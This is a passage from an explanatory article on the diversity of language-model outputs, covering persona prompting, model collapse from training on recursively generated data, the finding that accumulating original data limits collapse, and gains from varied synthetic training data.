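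Users can also vary the prompt. Giving GPT-4o random personas, such as a nursing student who works night shifts, raised the diversity of its product ideas from 0.679 to 0.757, close to the students' 0.773. Telling it to make its ideas bolder, and then bolder again, lowered diversity to 0.575, partly because it added a scent to many of the products. In Schaeffer and colleagues' tests, the best rewordings cut the share of the most common metaphor from 48% to about 35% of classifiable answers, but did not significantly increase the number of different ideas.

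### Training on generated data

If developers train new models on the output of old ones, the range of outputs could shrink further with each generation. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) call this model collapse in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. Rare content disappears first, and eventually the output bears little resemblance to the original data.

When each model is trained on the previous model's output, a subject can disappear even if every model learns its training data perfectly. Suppose 1 text in a collection of 1,000 is about pangolins. Each text a perfect model generates has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being about pangolins, so the chance that 1,000 generated texts include none is 0.999^1000, or 37%. If there are none, the next model never learns about pangolins, and neither does any model after it. The table shows the chance that a subject has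 disappeared when each collection replaces the one before.

| Rounds of training | 1 text in 1,000 at the start | 10 texts in 1,000 at the start |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | Under 0.01% |
| 5 | 73% | 4% |
| 10 | 84% | 18% |

Shumailov and colleagues saw a similar decline when they repeatedly fine-tuned a small language model, OPT-125m, on text generated by the previous version. When they kept a random 10% of the original data in each round, performance fell only slightly. They generated the text with a method that searches for highly probable continuations, which probably worsened the loss of rare material.

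Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, replied that new data usually add to old data instead of replacing them. They trained series of small language models on simple children's stories. Errors on stories withheld from training rose when each model learned only from its predecessor's stories, but stayed level or fell when each learned from the original stories plus everything generated since. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original stories, so the experiment shows the value of keeping the original data, not of human writing in particular.

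They also proved a version of this for a simple linear model. If new data replace old data, the error after ten rounds is ten times the error after one. If the data accumulate, the data from round *i* make up 1/*i* of the total and add at most 1/*i*² of the first round's error. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds 1.65, so the error stays below 1.65 times that of the first round, however many rounds follow.

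Keeping the original data worked less well for pictures. In a test with an older type of image generator trained on faces, it slowed the decline but did not stop it, and details such as glasses disappeared. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) notes that even a model that avoids collapse can end up worse than one trained only on real data if too much generated data accumulates. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) describes another remedy, adding new real data in every round. Such data may be getting harder to find, if Schaeffer and colleagues were right that their "human" metaphors included machine-written ones.

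Generated data can also improve a model if they are varied enough. Zhang and colleagues had two models write 1,000 mathematics questions each and fine-tuned three smaller models on them. The smaller models' average accuracy on mathematics tests fell from 32.8% to 30.6% when the questions came from ordinary prompts, but rose to between 36.1% and 37.5% when they came from versions of verbalized sampling. *Strategically Diverse Sampling for Self-Training* reports that a model improved at programming and story planning when trained on its own outputs, chosen to cover different approaches to each task.
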